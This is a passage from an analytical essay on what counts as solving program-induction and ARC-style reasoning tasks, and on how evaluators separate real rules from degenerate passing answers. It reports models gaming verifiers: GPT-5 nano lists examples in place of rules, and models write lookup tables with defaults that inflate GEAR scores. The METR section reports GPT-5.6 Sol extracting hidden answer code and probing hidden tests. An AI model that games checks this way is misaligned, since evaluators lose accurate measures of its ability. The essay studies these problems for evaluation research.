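| Agrees with the reference program | No, it is right on 103 of the 781 lists of up to four digits | Yes | A statement of which inputs count, then a run on all of them or a proof |
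| Simplest account of the examples | No | No, because the shorter first-digit program also fits | An agreed way to measure length, and a search for shorter programs |
| Intended reasoning | No | No | Evidence of how the solver reached the answer |

In RLVR, passing the check counts as solving the task, because nothing else affects the reward. Most leaderboards use the same standard. This definition is the easiest to test, but the result depends on the check. If the only held-out list were [2, 2, 0, 1], whose output is 7, the stored lists would pass.

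In *CodeARC*, Wei and colleagues want the solver's program to agree with the reference program, though in practice they accept it if their search finds no difference between the two. By this standard, a solver that chooses a different rule can be wrong even if that rule fits everything it saw.

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must produce the output grid for a new input. As Beger, Yi and colleagues explain in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), ARC is based on the assumption that a simple rule that fits the examples describes them better than a complicated one. In the digit-replacement task, this standard favours the first-digit program, which is wrong but shorter than the correct rule.

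Intended reasoning is the only standard that rejects the lucky guess for being a guess, but it is also the hardest to test.

### Right grid, wrong rule

Beger and colleagues tried to measure reasoning separately from results. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles in the ARC format, each about one concept such as "inside and outside". Models had to produce the grid and state their rule in words. The researchers then classified each rule as intended, unintended or incorrect. An unintended rule fits the examples but uses a different idea from the intended one.

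In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a line. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the correct grid, but its rule was to find the colours that occur least often, sort them by code number, and return the second smallest.

When the models received the puzzles as text and could use Python, about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude Sonnet 4. The figure for people was 7%. The difference between models and people is less certain than it looks, because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26%. People also saw pictures instead of code numbers, so they could not have used a rule like Claude's.

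A stated rule is imperfect evidence of reasoning. The grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, but a model could still have reached the grid another way. Each model also tried 48 test cases three times, and its rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54% to 56% of the cases that could be compared. A judgement about reasoning therefore applies to one attempt, and the same model may reason differently on the next.

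Models can also find the intended rule and still fail the check. When given the puzzles as images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. If solving a puzzle means finding the intended rule, o3's accuracy underestimates how many puzzles it solved as images and overestimates how many it solved as text.

### When several rules fit

Agreement with a reference program is a harsh standard when the solver can't tell which of several rules the author intended. He, Wu and colleagues (2025) don't use this standard in *GEAR*. They gave nine language models one to four example pairs from problems in four benchmarks, including ARC, and asked for programs that fit. They call this abduction, the search for possible explanations, but it is closer to induction.

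The models wrote 17,835 programs that fit the pairs they had seen. He and colleagues consider these equally plausible and report that grading against a single reference answer marks around 80% of such programs wrong.

Testing a program on further pairs is unfair to the model if solving the task means explaining the pairs it was given. But four pairs or fewer are weak evidence, and a program that fails on further pairs is wrong even if the model couldn't have inferred the right rule. Passing doesn't identify a single rule either. In a benchmark with on-or-off outputs, the programs that passed four further pairs gave about 1.5 different outputs per input, so they disagreed on roughly half the inputs.

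Few of the mistakes people make on ARC seem to come from following a different rule that also fits the examples. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit each puzzle's reference program to try to reproduce people's wrong grids. This worked for 49% of the 7,402 wrong attempts. Only 1.7% of the reproduced attempts matched a program that also fit every example, and the researchers call such programs arguably as valid as the reference. The true share could be higher, because the method looks only for programs a few edits away from the reference.

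*GEAR* scores a whole set of programs. Consistency is the share that fit the examples. Generalizability is the share of a large collection of inputs for which a program gives a definite output. Diversity has two measures. The first, γ, is the average number of different outputs per input. The second, β, compares two programs at a time, counting each input together with its output as one prediction:

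β = 1 − (predictions the two programs share) / (all different predictions from the two)

In the digit-replacement task, the correct rule and the program that counts each different digit once agree on three of the five held-out inputs. Together they make seven different predictions, so γ is 7/5 = 1.4 and β is 1 − 3/7 ≈ 0.57.

Although the prompt includes the instruction "no hard-coding", these scores penalize a plain lookup table but not one with a default. Five stored lists cover only 0.6% of the 781 possible lists, but adding "otherwise 7" raises generalizability to 100%. A model could also submit a second copy with 8 as the default. The two copies disagree on 776 lists, which gives a β of 0.997, almost the maximum.

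Training with these scores still improved results on pairs the models had not seen. With three programs per problem, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on new problems rose from 6.8% to 9.5%. Lookup tables would rarely pass unseen pairs, so they are unlikely to explain the gain. But the training also favoured programs that ran properly and fit the examples, so diversity may not explain it either.

### Solving without writing a rule

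A model can also predict the missing output directly, which leaves no program to compare with a reference. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter language model on the same ARC-style problems, some to write Python programs and others to predict the output grid.

Programs and direct prediction mostly solved different problems. The split remained when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points. Programs were better for counting, while direct prediction was better for judgements such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

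A tester can run a program on the examples and discard it if it fails. Li and colleagues therefore tried programs first and used direct prediction only when no program fit the examples, although about 9% of the programs that fit still gave the wrong output for the new grid. Their best combined system solved 56.75% of the puzzles, compared with 38% for programs alone and 43% for direct prediction alone. The average person solved 60.2%.

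Later systems combine the two in other ways. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) uses a direct prediction to choose between candidate programs. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, collects up to 29 answers that models reach through text, images or code, and has other models compare the reasoning behind them. His system scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the benchmark, when the best single model scored 54.2%. The result shows that varied attempts help. It doesn't show whether the original split persists in newer models, because Land did not train matched models as Li and colleagues did.

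*Tycho* (2026) applies the idea to ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games instead of fixed grids. The model can write a program that simulates the game, but doesn't have to if direct reasoning is enough. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) offers an explanation for the split: programs can combine many steps because each step is exact, while errors from approximate steps accumulate. This explanation fits the results of Li and colleagues but doesn't test them again.

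A model can write a program without having found a rule. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) describes Python programs that measured a grid's dimensions and used them to select a stored output. The researchers could remove these programs by checking whether a program's outputs appeared in its own code. This check works better for large grids than for small numbers.

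### Is a degenerate answer the author's fault?

One could object that no passing answer is degenerate, because it did what the task required, and an author who wanted something else should have asked for it. This objection is persuasive when the instructions ask only for a match, as in an abduction task that accepts any working input.

The objection is weaker when the instructions call for a rule. Helff and colleagues print a sample train puzzle whose instructions call for a minimal rule "capturing the key underlying relational pattern". A list of train names does not follow those instructions, even if the verifier accepts it. The task's author is still at fault for using a verifier that does not check what the instructions call for.

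A pass can be weak evidence of reasoning ability, regardless of who is at fault. If an exam has the answers printed on the back, the examiner is to blame, but a high mark is still poor evidence that the student knows the subject.

Better wording helps, but each version has a weakness. In the digit-replacement task, "write a program that reproduces these pairs" allows a program that stores the lists. "Write the shortest program" favours the first-digit program. "Write a program that also works on other lists" describes the goal, but the solver may not have enough examples to reach it. "No hard-coding", taken literally, would also forbid the five digit values in the correct rule.

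Models don't always follow such instructions, either, as GPT-5 nano's lists of trains show.

### Can't find the rule, or doesn't need to?

A model may list examples because it can't find the rule or because listing is an easier way to pass. Helff and colleagues say that listing is "not a failure of understanding", but they also describe it as a fallback for puzzles that are too hard for the model. Both can be true. If a model finds the rule with probability r, and a list passes with probability a, then listing raises its expected reward by

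a − r

On the train puzzles, the extensional check accepts any correct list, so a is close to 1. GPT-5 nano found the rule for 99% of the easiest puzzles and 3% of the hardest. Listing the trains would therefore raise its average score by about 0.01 on the easiest puzzles and 0.97 on the hardest. It listed no trains on the easiest puzzles, which fits this account.

Being unable to solve a puzzle isn't enough to make a model list trains, however. GPT-4o failed nearly all the hardest puzzles but never listed trains, and GPT-5 failed about 125 of them on the stricter check but listed trains only once.

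A tester can separate the two explanations by discouraging listing and seeing what the model does instead, or by using puzzles the model is known to solve.

| Test | If the model can't find the rule | If listing is only easier |
|---|---|---|
| Train it with a stricter check | Failures replace lists | Rules replace lists |
| Forbid lists in the prompt | Failures replace lists | Rules replace lists |
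| Use puzzles it has solved before | It rarely lists | It often lists |

A stricter check changes a model's answers only if it is used in training or mentioned in the prompt. In one experiment, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a model with different verifiers. The most useful comparison would be how many real rules each copy found by the end of training. If the copy with the stricter check found more, the other copy was probably listing trains on puzzles it could have learned to solve. Helff and colleagues discuss only the gap between the two rewards within each run.

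Instructions are easier to test. Zhong and colleagues found that strict instructions almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on one set of coding tasks. But those tasks had no honest solution, so the experiment could not show whether honest answers would replace the cheating.

Testing a model on puzzles it can solve requires several attempts at each puzzle, but Helff and colleagues gave each model only one attempt per puzzle. Suppose a model finds the rule in 8 of 20 attempts at a puzzle and lists trains in the other 12. Inability doesn't fully explain the lists, because the model can find the rule at least some of the time. If it lists trains all 20 times, inability is more likely, but the model could still be able to find the rule and just have a strong habit of listing.

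None of these tests shows whether a model listed trains on purpose. Helff and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't determine whether a shortcut is explicit in a model's reasoning, so their description of the shortcut as a "deliberate fallback" in larger models is speculative.

### Three estimates for one model

A measurement of ability can change greatly depending on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time it takes a person) that the model completes half the time.

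GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
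|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

If cheating counts as success, the model only has to pass the check. METR normally counts it as failure, which requires the model to follow the rules but also assumes that it couldn't have completed any of those attempts honestly. None, some or all of them might have succeeded if the model had worked honestly. As measures of honest ability, 11.3 hours (cheating counted as failure) and 270 hours (cheating counted as success) are therefore closer to lower and upper limits than to competing estimates. Leaving the attempts out doesn't solve the problem, because METR then had no data for several informative long tasks.

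The tasks also limit what METR can measure. According to METR (2026), the suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five are meant to take 16 hours or more, so an estimate of 270 hours is far outside the tested range. The same article gives Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore rank below that model or far above it, depending on how METR counts cheating.

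METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It believes, partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model's software abilities are not far beyond those of its strongest competitors. It also thinks the prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Repeating the tasks with an explicit ban on these methods could show how many the model can complete without them, if it obeys the ban.
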